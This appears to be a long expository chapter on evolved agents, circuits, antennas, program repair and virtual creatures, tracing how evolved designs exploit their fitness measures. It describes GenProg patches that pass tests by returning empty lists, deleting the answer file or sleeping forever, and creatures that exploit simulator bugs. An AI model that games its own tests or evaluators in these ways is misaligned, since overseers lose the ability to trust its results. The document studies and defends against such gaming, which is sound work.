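The combination came first again, and learning alone came second. The bottom row is odd because the evolving populations died out 68 steps sooner on average than those with fixed random weights. Learning acts from an agent's first steps, while selection needs generations, so a limit of 2,000 steps puts evolution at a disadvantage. But this would only explain why evolution added little to random weights, not why it did worse, and Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo do not explain the difference. Their result supports the advantage of combining learning with evolution over short periods, but leaves open what evolution alone can do over long ones.

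In this remake at least, the designers' choice of controller made a larger difference to survival than adding evolution did. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with lists of two if-then rules, which learning could adjust gradually. Agents using these rules survived for a mean of 1,277 steps with learning and evolution, and 1,149 with learning alone, which was still 74 more than neural networks achieved with both.

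Ackley also tried to improve on evolution by hand. According to *Artificial Evolution*, a chapter of the journalist Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*, the most successful evolved individuals in this world lived for 25,000 steps. Ackley noticed some resources that they did not use, and edited their genomes so that they would. The edited individuals did better than any before them, but their populations stayed smaller than the evolved ones. These populations never died out, but Ackley thought they were unlikely to last more than 300 generations. Kelly concludes that what is best for an individual is not necessarily best for its species. He gives no population figures, so the story illustrates this possibility without establishing it. It does show that Ackley, who knew every rule of the world, misjudged how his edits would affect the population.

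### How learned behaviour became innate, and the goals decayed

Ackley and Littman also ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit, until it died out. The run lasted more than three million steps, and they reported two effects involving the inherited goals. The first is the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin. He argued in 1896 that behaviour animals at first have to learn can later become innate, even though no animal inherits what its parents learned.

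In *Learning and Evolution*, Nolfi and Floreano (1999) explain the effect with a model that Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan published in 1987. A network has 20 possible connections and is useful only if all 20 are set correctly. There are 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, and a network with 19 correct settings does no better than one with none, so selection cannot favour networks that are partly correct. Hinton and Nowlan allowed genes to leave a connection open, and an individual to try random settings for its open connections during its life. An individual with 15 correct genes and 5 open ones has only 32 combinations to try. One with 16 correct and 4 open has only 16 combinations, so on average it finds the solution sooner and benefits from it for longer. Selection therefore gradually replaces open genes with correct fixed ones.

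In Ackley and Littman's world, early agents had to learn that plants were good for them. They could learn this because selection had favoured evaluation networks that gave plants a high value. But an agent that approached plants from birth could eat sooner than one that had to learn to, so over many generations ordinary selection built this behaviour into the inherited starting weights of the action network.

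Not every learned behaviour becomes innate in this way. Nolfi and Floreano cite a 1997 study in which Giles Mayley varied how much fitness individuals lost while they were still learning. The greater the loss, the more strongly evolution made the behaviour innate. The effect also depended on how closely the changes that learning makes to a network resemble those that mutation makes. In Hinton and Nowlan's model the two kinds of change are the same, which helps learned behaviour become innate.

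The second effect, which Ackley and Littman called shielding, follows from the first. Once agents approach plants from birth, they depend much less on an evaluation network that rates plants highly. A mutation that spoils the evaluation then does little harm, because the inherited behaviour keeps the agents fed, and the mutation can spread by chance, much like the liking for green objects. The agents still eat plants, but the network that represents their goals may no longer favour them, and an observer could not tell from the behaviour whether an inherited goal or an inherited habit was responsible.

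In a successor to this work, *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), agents' reward functions change within their lifetimes as they learn, without outside intervention. The population abandoned a behaviour that was rewarded at first but eventually did harm, and it responded appropriately to unfamiliar objects.

### Motivation without a health gauge

Ackley and Littman's setup made it somewhat easier for their agents to evolve goals. Batali and Grundy (1996) point out in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that the evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, which determined death and reproduction. The network needed little more than positive weights on those two inputs to be roughly right.

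Batali and Grundy use the term "motivation system" for the mechanism by which an animal judges how its actions affect its fitness, and argue that at least part of it must be innate. An animal that learned what to value would need another evaluation to guide that learning. If it had learned that one too, it would need a third, and so on without end. Pleasure and pain are not properties of the physical environment, so animals must have evolved to feel pleasure in conditions that benefit them.

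To remove the hints, Batali and Grundy used abstract worlds in which nothing marks the boundary between the agent's body and its surroundings. Each world has 16 states and four actions that lead from one state to another. The agent's networks receive the state as four binary digits, none of which is labelled "energy" or anything else. The experimenters wrote a table that sets how much fitness each state brings.

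In the count-flip world, each action flips one of the state's four digits. A state with two 1s is worth +1, a state with three or four is worth −1, and a state with one or none is worth 0. From 0111, flipping any of the three 1s leads to a state worth +1, while flipping the 0 leads to 1111, which is worth −1. An agent cannot stay in a good state, because every action changes the number of 1s. The best it can do is alternate between states with two 1s and states with one, for an average of 0.5 per step. In a second world, mod-inc, each action adds a number from 0 to 3 to the state's number. An agent in state 5, which is worth +1, can stay there by always adding 0. The difficulty is in recognising the good states, because a state's value depends on its remainder after division by 3, which is hard for a network to work out from binary digits.

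In some combinations of world and network, but not others, populations evolved motivation systems accurate enough for learning to improve the agents' behaviour, and some of what early generations learned later became innate. Even these systems had systematic distortions, which often improved behaviour. Batali and Grundy attribute this to the distortions exploiting regularities in the world and making some features easier to learn. For example, agents might learn the difference between a good state and a bad one faster from a system that exaggerates it than from an accurate one.

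Batali and Grundy specified in exact numbers what was good for the agents, but what the agents came to value still deviated from it. This happened because selection acted on fitness, and so on what agents did after they had learned. It favoured accurate valuation only so far as accuracy led to better actions.

Learning can help agents find food even when what they learn has nothing to do with food. Nolfi and Floreano describe an experiment from 1994 with 100 agents on a grid that contained ten pieces of food. The 20 agents that ate the most left five copies each, with random changes to five weights. During their lives, the agents also learned to predict what their sensors would register after their next movement. Offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned. After a few generations, individuals became better at finding food during their lives, and the population did better than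 one that did not learn. Prediction and action shared the network's inner neurons, so learning to predict also changed how the agents moved. Selection could then favour starting weights for which this change was useful.

### Food, poison and a command neuron

Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (2001), in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, returned to an explicit fitness function and looked for unexpected results inside the network. Their agents live in a walled grid with poison scattered throughout and food only in a zone in the south-western corner. An agent has 150 steps, and at each step it can move forward, turn or try to eat. The researchers specified the preference for food over poison directly, by defining fitness as the amount of food eaten minus the amount of poison eaten, divided by the amount of food available.

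The agents can detect an object in their own cell and in the three cells ahead, but not whether it is food or poison. A separate smell sensor distinguishes the two only when the agent stands on the object, and gives random readings when there is nothing underneath. An agent therefore cannot choose food over poison from a distance.

Each run began with 100 agents with random neural controllers. Their average fitness was about −0.05, slightly lower than that of an agent that ate nothing. Evolution then set the network weights over 10,000 to 30,000 generations. The networks had 15 to 50 neurons, and the inner neurons and outputs were all connected to one another.

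The successful agents switched between two modes. When exploring, they moved in straight lines, ignored objects to either side and turned at walls. When grazing, they turned to examine objects beside them and stayed in a small area. They mostly explored outside the food zone and grazed inside it. The researchers had not rewarded these modes, but they could devise such a strategy themselves, since a program they wrote by hand for comparison followed the same idea.

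The researchers had not specified how a network should switch between exploring and grazing. In every successful agent, they found a single neuron that controlled the switch. When they held this neuron active, the agent explored, wherever it was; when they held it silent, the agent grazed. Biologists call similar cells in animals command neurons. Holding the neuron at a fixed level gives stronger evidence than a correlation between its activity and the agent's behaviour, because it shows that the neuron's state causes the change.

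Some of the agents also had a sensor for their position in the arena. Their command neuron was active outside the food zone and silent inside. It also stayed silent a little beyond the border when the agent faced outwards, so an agent that had left the zone by accident kept turning and was more likely to come back. This gave them an advantage over the hand-written program, which ignored direction.

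Agents without the position sensor couldn't tell where they were, but they had a command neuron that seemed to respond to location in much the same way. The researchers found that it worked as a short-term memory. The neuron fell silent immediately after a meal and became more likely to reactivate with each further step, so agents kept searching nearby after eating and moved on if they found nothing for a while. The researchers described this memory with a two-parameter model, and the evolved values were close to optimal. These agents scored higher than the best program without memory that the researchers could write, and higher than agents trained with a standard learning algorithm that also lacked memory.

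Aharonov-Barki and colleagues compared agents with and without a position sensor by moving the food from the south-western corner to the middle of the northern wall. Agents without the sensor started grazing at the new site. Those with it kept treating the corner as the food zone, and their score fell almost to zero. They had evolved a preference for the place where the food had always been.

### Circles, diamonds and width

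The cognitive scientist Randall Beer specified a preference even more directly, by evolving agents to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Each agent slides left and right along the floor while one object at a time falls from above. Seven distance sensors point upwards in a fan and feed a network of five inner neurons and two motor neurons. Beer wondered whether an agent would contain anything like a circle detector, and suspected it would tell smooth objects from pointed ones.

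In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, Fitzpatrick followed Beer's specifications. With a population of 100, a fully competent agent appeared after several thousand generations. It first approached every object, then either stayed underneath or moved away. When Fitzpatrick changed the object's shape in mid-fall, the agent responded to the new shape only if the change came early enough. If the change came later, the agent continued catching or avoiding the object, even with the new shape in full view.

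The agent responded to an object's width, not its shape. Beer had specified circles with a diameter of 30 units and diamonds with sides of 30. Seen from below, the diamonds were 30√2 (about 42.4) units wide, so they were always wider than the circles. The agent avoided a circle that Fitzpatrick had enlarged to a width of 42.4 and caught a diamond that he had shrunk to a width of 30. It approached objects between about 20 and 30 units wide and avoided all others, including circles smaller than 20. Every agent that he evolved to Beer's specifications relied on width in some way.

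To find the mechanism, Fitzpatrick then made one sensor at a time register the wrong shape while the others registered the right one, and found that only two of the seven mattered much. As the agent moved under a diamond, both sensors detected it at the same time for a while. Under a circle, there was a gap between one sensor losing the object and the other picking it up. By artificially changing the length of this gap, Fitzpatrick could vary the agent's response from full attraction to full repulsion.

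The activity of all five inner neurons varied with the width of the object, so any of them might have been mistaken for a diamond detector. He tested them by briefly disturbing one neuron at a time. Disturbing either of two neurons could make the agent treat a diamond as a circle, but only during a short period of the fall. Disturbing any of the other three had little effect at any time. As with the command neuron, an intervention was needed to distinguish the neurons that caused the behaviour from those that only varied along with it.

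Fitzpatrick doubts that Beer meant agents to be able to tell the objects apart by width alone. The fitness function required the agent to catch one set of objects and avoid another, and width distinguished the two sets perfectly, so selection did not favour attention to corners. Fitzpatrick had limited success when he gave circles and diamonds the same width. His best agent, which was unreliable, moved to a particular distance from the object at a particular time, then drifted closer or further away depending on small differences in its sensor readings. He thought that evolving agents with circles and diamonds of many sizes would work better, but this made the problem too hard for the computing power he had.

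## Evolved programs and circuits, 1992–2013

Shortcuts like the reliance on width in Fitzpatrick's agents matter more when engineers evolve computer programs and electronic circuits that they intend to use. An evolved design may do exactly what its designer wanted in a way nobody can explain, or it may score highly and be useless for anything else.

### From Friedberg to Koza

In 1958, R. M. Friedberg at IBM tried to make a computer improve its own program. His procedure made random changes to one short machine-code program, ran it, and recorded only whether the run succeeded. For each position in the program, it then favoured the instruction that had most often been there during successful runs. Its success was limited to very simple tasks, such as copying a single bit. The procedure credited each instruction separately, although machine-code instructions are useful only in combination.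 It also scored a program that was almost right the same as a hopeless one.

John Koza's book *Genetic Programming* (1992) differs on both points. Koza evolved populations of whole programs, so that instructions that worked well together could survive together, and he scored each program by how close it came to the right answers. For example, if the target is 2·x + 1, tested at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the program x·x + 1 has a total error of 4 and 2·x − 3 has a total error of 16. Friedberg's procedure would have counted both as failures, but a graded score lets selection favour the first. Koza also wrote his programs as trees, so crossover could exchange whole branches and still produce a program that runs.

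Nichael Cramer had already evolved program trees in 1985, but Koza applied the method to many kinds of problems and made it widely known. In 2010 he listed 77 results that he considered competitive with human work.

### Why programs fill with code that does nothing

Over a long run, program trees usually bloat. They fill with useless code and keep growing while their scores hardly improve. This surprised people because a fitness function that measures only correct answers neither rewards nor punishes length.

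One explanation is that useless code protects a program's offspring. In the program (2·x + 1) + 0·B, where B is a branch of any size, multiplication by zero cancels whatever B computes, so a change inside B doesn't affect the output. If a share u of a program is useless in this way, a single random change at a random point preserves the program's behaviour with probability at least u. The probability can be higher because some changes to working code also have no effect.

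The program above has 8 nodes outside B. If B has 12 nodes, u is 12/20, or 60 per cent. If B has 72 nodes, u is 72/80, or 90 per cent. Suppose both versions leave the same number of offspring, each offspring carries one change, and any change outside B ruins the program. The longer version then leaves 1.5 times as many intact offspring as the shorter one. If the proportions stay the same, it has about 58 times as many intact descendants after ten generations, even though the two versions score the same.

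Real programs are less fragile than this. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* that about 30 per cent of random mutations to ordinary source code do no harm. If 30 per cent of the changes outside B were also harmless, the two versions would have 72 and 93 per cent chances of staying intact. The advantage over ten generations would fall from 58-fold to about 13-fold, which is still large.

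Whether extra code protects the working part of a program depends on how the algorithm makes its changes. Tree crossover usually cuts each parent once, however large the tree is, so extra code makes the cut less likely to land in the working part. If each node instead mutates with a fixed probability, a longer program has more mutations in total and its working part is no safer.

Programs can also grow when the extra code gives them no protection. Crossover can insert a branch of any size into unused code without doing harm, but if it removes a branch larger than the unused code, it also removes working code. Far more long programs than short ones compute the same function, so a random walk among equally good programs tends to lead to longer ones. Researchers still debate how much each cause contributes. Experimenters limit the depth of the trees or lower the scores of longer programs, because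 bloated programs take up memory and run slowly.

### A chip that told two tones apart

Evolution can use properties of a physical circuit that its diagram does not show, whereas a program tree computes the same result on every correctly working computer. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved circuits directly on a chip instead of in simulation. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the first such experiment on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose connections and logic functions can be changed by writing to its memory.

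The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by keeping its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. Each cell could receive signals from its four neighbours, combine them by a logic function and pass signals on. A genome of 1,800 bits set the connections and functions of the 100 cells.

Thompson did not allow a clock or capacitors, though a clock or a few capacitors would have made the task trivial. A cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought that 100 cells could not measure such long periods without outside help.

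Thompson started with 50 random genomes. To score a circuit, he played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured its average output voltage during each burst. The score was the difference between the averages for the two tones. Each evaluation took five seconds, and the whole run took two to three weeks.

In earlier attempts, Thompson had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1, and evolution had failed because small improvements earned nothing. The measuring equipment also responded slightly differently to the two tones, so circuits that merely connected the input to the output could earn points, and populations got stuck on them. Thompson therefore adjusted the scoring formula so that a plain connection scored zero.

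In the first generation, the best circuit produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and scored just above zero because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input. Around generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with waveforms that a digital designer would consider absurd. By generation 2,800 the two output levels had swapped, which did not affect the score because the formula ignored the sign of the difference. The last visible errors disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped the run at 5,000.

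### Cells with no connection to the output

To find which parts of the final circuit mattered, Thompson held the output of one cell after another at a constant value and checked whether the circuit still worked. He could do this to all but 32 of the 100 cells without stopping the circuit from working. But some of these 32 had no path of wires or functions to the output. Holding any one of a few such cells in a corner constant had only a slight effect, such as a delay or an occasional false pulse. Holding another one constant severely impaired the circuit's performance, although none of the neighbouring cells used that cell's function output.

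Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which. Logic gates are made of transistors that amplify strongly, which designers drive fully on or off. The evolved circuit was not limited to these two states. Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that later analysis traced its timing to a subtle analogue property, possibly unintended capacitance, which changed the circuit's internal delays according to the input frequency.

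The small number of working cells may have the same explanation as bloat. Thompson notes that populations like his tend towards genomes that mutations damage less, and that this tendency may have reduced the number of cells his circuit used. His mutation rate changed an average of 2.7 bits in each offspring. About 7 per cent of mutated copies would escape damage if all 1,800 bits mattered, compared with about 42 per cent if only the 576 bits belonging to 32 cells did. Because Thompson's genome had a fixed length, protection could come only from a smaller working part, whereas a program tree can also add useless code.

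### Temperature and place

The circuit also worked at frequencies other than the two used to evolve it. It gave a steady 5 volts for every frequency tested above about 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for those below about 1.6 kHz.

The circuit worked perfectly across the range of temperatures in which it had evolved, about 31 °C give or take 5 degrees. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones began to flicker briefly to the wrong level. The circuit had no clock and relied for timing on the natural delays of its components, which change with temperature.

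Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit also exploited manufacturing peculiarities of its particular chip. Thompson expected this kind of dependence, but his 1996 paper reports a milder test, in which he loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 area of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score, which shows that its design depended on its exact place in the silicon. Another member of the population was within 0.1 per cent of perfect in the new area, and after only 100 more generations the population again contained a perfect circuit.

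### The circuit that became a radio

Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, let evolution use even more of the physical surroundings. In 2002 he and Jon Bird described experiments on a board whose programmable switches could connect ten transistors in almost any way. They wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal by itself. Conventional oscillators set their frequency with capacitors, which take up a lot of space on a chip, so Layzell wanted to avoid them.

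A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so when Layzell rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, evolution had nothing to select. He therefore added a reward for any strong output, even noise, and a second reward for a frequency close to the target and constant over 20 samples. Ten of 20 runs then produced true oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency.

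Some other circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. Sampling lasted only two milliseconds, and the signals were apparently steady enough over that time to pass for an oscillation. Copper tracks on the circuit board, connected to an open switch, served as the aerial. The input was so sensitive that the output voltage of many non-oscillating circuits rose when somebody held a hand near them.

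Removing the reward for noise would have eliminated the radios, but it would also have left the true oscillators without a starting point. A longer sampling period, or a test with the nearby computers switched off, might have excluded the radios while keeping that starting point.

The true oscillators were also sensitive to their surroundings. Some stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was unplugged. They worked again when reloaded, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the switches were set in the original order. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a connection to ground and failed without it. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed an oscillator's frequency by as much as 30 per cent.

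Bird and Layzell argue that simulated evolution cannot produce a new sense in this way, because the programmer must decide in advance which influences can reach an agent. This is true of physical influences such as radio waves, which are absent from a simulation unless somebody programs them in. But a programmer can still overlook information that agents can use in an existing input, as Ofria did with his fixed test inputs in Avida.

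### Attempts to make evolved hardware portable

Thompson proposed to test each circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, kept at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit would score well only if it worked under all these conditions. The chips could run in parallel, so evolution would take no longer. Thompson did not promise success, since no set of test chips can represent every chip and condition. Bird and Layzell compare the problem to specialisation in organisms, which become generalists only where their environment varies a lot.

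Making the conditions more varied removes some of the resources that made the evolved designs so compact. Designers normally ignore the peculiarities of individual transistors so that a circuit will work on every copy of a chip. A circuit that must work on ten different chips can no longer rely on those peculiarities either.

According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, which looks back on Thompson's experiment after 25 years, researchers still work on evolvable hardware, but it has apparently not found a mainstream application. The same configuration behaves differently on two chips, and engineers now use these differences to give each chip an identifier that is hard to copy. They call this a physical unclonable function.

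### An antenna that flew

Antennas are easier to move from the computer to the real world, because a wire of a given shape behaves much the same each time it is made, if it is made accurately enough. In 2006 NASA launched an evolved antenna on its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission of three satellites, each about half a metre across and about 25 kilograms. The antenna had to fit into a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide, work at two frequencies, and radiate evenly in all directions around the satellite.

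Linden, Hornby and colleagues used genomes that were small programs for building a wire. One instruction added a straight piece of a given length, and others changed the direction of the next piece. Electromagnetic simulation software predicted each antenna's performance. The fitness function multiplied penalties for weak signals in the required directions by a penalty for power reflected back to the transmitter instead of radiated. Lower scores were better, and the reflection penalty stopped falling once reflection was comfortably below the limit, so reducing it further did not improve the score.

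The first successful design had four identical arms. NASA then moved the satellites to a lower orbit, where the antenna also had to send a signal straight upwards. Four symmetrical arms cannot do this because their signals cancel in that direction. The researchers changed the building rules to produce a single arm and ruled out branching wires, which had been difficult to make precisely. They also adjusted the fitness function, and had a new antenna in less than a month.

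A contractor had designed a conventional antenna for the mission, with four wires wound in a spiral. Each satellite carries two antennas, so the researchers measured pairs of them on a full-size model of the satellite:

| Antennas on the model | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two conventional | 38% |
| One conventional, one evolved | 80% |
| Two evolved | 93% |

These percentages may not apply exactly to the antenna that flew, because the published radiation patterns from the model show a different evolved antenna. The flown antenna passed its own tests in a chamber that absorbs echoes. Linden and colleagues report that the evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the conventional one, and needed no extra circuit to coordinate its wires.

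The bent wire looks organic, and Linden and colleagues doubt that an expert would have designed it, but its performance holds up outside the software that scored it. This requires an accurate simulator, since selection can also favour designs that exploit faults in simulated physics. Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, also allowed for differences between the simulated wire and a real one by simulating random manufacturing errors and keeping the worse score. A design that worked only if its shape was exact therefore had little chance of being selected. This resembles Thompson's plan to use several chips, but errors in a wire's shape are much easier to simulate than all the differences between chips.

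### Patches that passed the tests

Software is often judged by a set of tests, and a program can pass them all and still be wrong. GenProg, which Westley Weimer and his colleagues introduced in 2009, evolves patches for faulty programs written by people. It starts with the faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails because of the fault. It then deletes, copies and rearranges pieces of the program's own code, and variants that pass more tests leave more offspring.

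This works more often than one might expect because, as Le Goues and colleagues explain, the code needed for a repair often exists elsewhere in the same program, and a change of one or two lines can fix many faults. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, an earlier evaluation by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, reported repairs for 55 of 105 faults at a cost of 8 dollars each. However, GenProg stops when a variant passes all its tests, which does not guarantee that the repair is correct. Other researchers checked patches from GenProg and three similar tools against formal specifications and found that, in the cases studied, the tools were more likely to accept a false repair than to produce a real one.

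Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, gives several examples of patches that passed without repairing anything:

| What the tests required | What the patched program did | What nobody checked |
|---|---|---|
| A sorting program's output is in order | Always returned an empty list | Whether the output contains all the items from the input |
| The output matches a file with the correct answers | Deleted that file and produced no output | Whether the file still exists and is unchanged |
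| The program does not use too much processor time | Slept forever | Whether the program ever finishes |
| A web server answers five ordinary requests for pages | Lost the ability to receive data from users, which contained the fault | Whether users can still send data |

An empty list has no items out of order, so it fully meets the first requirement. The limit on processor time was meant to catch endless loops, but a sleeping program uses almost no processor time, so only a limit on elapsed time would have stopped it. For the web server, adding a sixth test was enough to produce a good repair.

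The case of the deleted file differs from the others because one program changed the scores of the rest. Lehman and colleagues report that many perfect scores appeared suddenly after several generations. Once a single program had removed the correct answers, the faulty comparison gave full marks to that program and its competitors. Selection therefore did not favour the program that had deleted the file. A random change caused the deletion, which affected the other programs because the evaluator did not restore the file between runs.

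Another patch succeeded because two pieces of testing software differently interpreted the number a program returns when it ends. A patched version of the programming language PHP that always crashed therefore counted as having passed. The tests themselves may have been adequate in this case, but the evaluator reported their results wrongly.

Weimer recommends asking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. An empty program would pass a test that only requires it to finish within ten seconds, or one that only checks that the output does not contain a forbidden word. These questions are easy to ask before a run, but they would not have revealed the fault in the web server's tests, because a server that has lost one function still answers ordinary requests.

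### Telling a strange design from a false one

How easily people can explain a design is a poor guide to whether it works. The sorting patch can be explained in one sentence, but it does not sort anything. Thompson's circuit did its job and even handled tones it had never received, although he could not explain how some of its cells contributed. Layzell's true oscillators were just as hard to explain. A simulation that included all the unintended capacitance he expected in the circuit did not oscillate.

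A better way to distinguish them is to change something the score did not cover. Thompson's circuit passed when he changed the frequency and failed when he changed the temperature too much, so it was a real tone detector with a narrow working range. The antenna passed when the researchers tested a physical wire version instead of calculating its performance. The radio circuits produced a strong output only while a nearby computer supplied the signal, so they were working receivers but not oscillators. The sorting patch fails any test that compares its output with a non-empty list.

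How much such a failure matters depends on what people need. Le Goues and colleagues describe how GenProg repaired OpenLDAP, a program for managing directories, by removing a faulty loop. This limited certain labels to values up to 127. The developers' repair kept the larger values, but the program defines only 30 labels, so both versions behave identically in practice. In another case, GenProg closed a security hole in a web server's copy of PHP by disabling the function that replaces single characters in text. The researchers replayed 12,000 recorded PHP requests, and the share of answers that differed by even one byte was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Hardly anyone using that server would have noticed the missing function, but the repaired PHP would have failed for a programmer who relied on it elsewhere.

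## Evolved bodies and the simulators they exploited, 1994–2018

The software that scored NASA's antenna accurately predicted how a real wire would behave. Simulators of moving bodies have often been less accurate, and evolution has repeatedly produced creatures that move well only because of an error in the simulated physics. Some early cases come from the block creatures in the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims's video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994). Sims evolved their bodies and neural controllers together, selecting for swimming, walking, jumping or following a light.

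### A genome that grows a body

Sims's genome is a set of growth instructions in the form of nodes and connections. Each node describes one rigid block, including its dimensions and the joint that attaches it to the previous block. Each connection sets the next block's position, angle and scale, and whether it is mirrored. A node can also connect to itself, with a limit on the number of repeats.

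For example, one node might describe a body segment that repeats four times, and two connections, one of them mirrored, might link it to a second node that describes a leg. These two nodes produce a body with four segments and eight legs. A single mutation that increases the leg length in the second node lengthens all eight legs.

Each node also contains part of the controller. Sensors measure joint angles, contact or the direction of a light, and the outputs drive the joints. The neurons between them add, multiply, store a value or produce a regular wave, so a limb can swing rhythmically without any input. Because these neurons belong to the node, each copy of the leg includes a copy of its controller.

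Sims typically started with 300 random genomes. In each generation he kept the best fifth and filled the other places with their offspring. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on 32 processors.

### Falling as a way to travel

Lehman and colleagues report that, on land, a creature's fitness was its average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further.

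Taller bodies could gain more speed by falling. The centre of mass of a uniform pole of height h is h/2 above the ground. If all the energy from its fall went into horizontal motion, its speed v would satisfy ½v² = g·h/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. This gives v = √(gh). Toppling produces less horizontal speed because much of the motion is downwards. If the foot of a thin pole stays in place, the horizontal speed of its centre peaks at √(gh)/3, when the pole leans at about 48 degrees.

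The average over the trial depends on how far the pole travels. Its centre moves h/2 if the pole lies still where it falls, and 3h/2 if it turns end over end once more.

| Height of pole | Peak horizontal speed | Average over 10 seconds, one fall | Average over 10 seconds, one more turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.05 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| 4 m | 2.1 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.60 m/s |
| 9 m | 3.1 m/s | 0.45 m/s | 1.35 m/s |

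A one-metre pole scores 0.05 m/s by falling over once, five times the score of a creature that shuffles forward at 0.01 m/s, and the pole needs no controller.

The short trial favours the pole, which can fall only once. Over 100 seconds, the pole's average speed would be a tenth as high, while a walker's would stay the same. But 100-second trials would have taken up to ten times as much computing, and a nine-metre pole would still have beaten the shuffler.

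Sims found a simpler remedy. Before measuring speed, he ran the simulation without muscle forces or friction until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. Tall creatures therefore fell before the measurement started. Without friction, the ground cannot push a body sideways, so the centre of mass sinks straight down and the creature gains no forward speed from the fall.

He took a similar precaution with swimmers, giving more weight to their speed in the last part of the trial so that a creature gained less from a single push at the start.

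### Odd gaits that broke no rule

After excluding falling, Sims evolved creatures that crawled, hopped or pulled themselves along like inchworms. Some wagged an appendage in the air, which rocked the body forwards. Sims accepted this as walking because he used the word for any movement over land. *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (2024) reports the same behaviour in a much newer simulator, where some robots moved forwards by swinging limbs that never touched the ground.

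Experimenters who dislike such a gait can penalise it, but the penalty has to exceed the fitness the gait adds. *Emergent Morphology* describes simulated walkers with heads. The fitness function rewarded locomotion and a head held high, and penalised head movement and collisions with the ground. All populations became better at moving, but in some, the walkers swung their heads wildly to shift their centre of mass, or used them as feet. Selection still favours swinging the head if it adds ten points for locomotion and loses three in penalties.

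### Energy from a calculation error

Other creatures scored well because Sims's simulator gave them energy they should not have had. According to Lehman and colleagues, he at first calculated motion with the Euler method, which divides time into short steps and treats speed and force as constant within each step. This works well for slow movements, but in fast ones the force changes noticeably during a step, and the errors add up.

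A weight on a spring illustrates the problem. As the weight moves outwards, the spring's pull grows, but the Euler method uses the weaker pull from the start of the step, so the weight slows down too little. On the way back, it uses a pull that is too strong, so the weight speeds up too much. Both errors add energy. If the weight swings f times per second and each step lasts Δt seconds, every step multiplies the energy by

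1 + (2πf·Δt)²

At 1,000 steps per second, a weight that swings once per second gains about 4 per cent in energy each second, while the energy of one that swings ten times per second multiplies by about 51 each second.

Sims's simulated swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. Although the swimmers lost energy to the water, the simulation's errors grew with the speed of their movements. Sims's published system uses a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and shortens the time step when necessary.

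The jumpers exploited a bug in the collision code that threw a creature into the air if it brought the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way. In reality this is impossible, because the forces between two colliding parts of a body are equal and opposite and cannot move its centre of mass. A bug in how the simulator conserved momentum similarly let creatures with paddle-like appendages in other runs move by hitting themselves.

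### Two ways to measure a jump

Peter Krcah used a different simulator to build on Sims's work. *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* (2013) describes his algorithm, which starts from minimal bodies and divides the population into species so that new designs have time to improve. Lehman and colleagues recount experiments in which Krcah wanted creatures that jump as high as possible.

He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced what he wanted, creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. But sometimes they produced a tall tower that stood still and scored well because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

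Krcah then changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had been lowest at the beginning. A motionless tower scores nothing on this measure. Some very tall creatures now appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they were falling over instead of jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and as it turned over, the foot swung high into the air.

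The table compares three creatures on Krcah's two measures and on one that Sims had used, the height of the creature's lowest part. The tower and the pole are invented examples, and each creature's centre of gravity is assumed to start halfway up.

| Creature | Highest centre of gravity | Highest position of the block that was lowest at the start | Greatest height of whichever part is lowest at the time |
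|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm tall, jumps 7 cm | 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| 30 cm tower, stands still | 15 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 70 cm pole, turns upside down | 35 cm | about 70 cm | about 0 cm |

Only the last measure ranks the jumper first, because a creature that turns over still has some part near the ground. But this measure would not have excluded Sims's own false jumpers, because their whole bodies left the ground in the simulation. The fault was in the simulated physics, so a better definition of a jump could not have fixed it.

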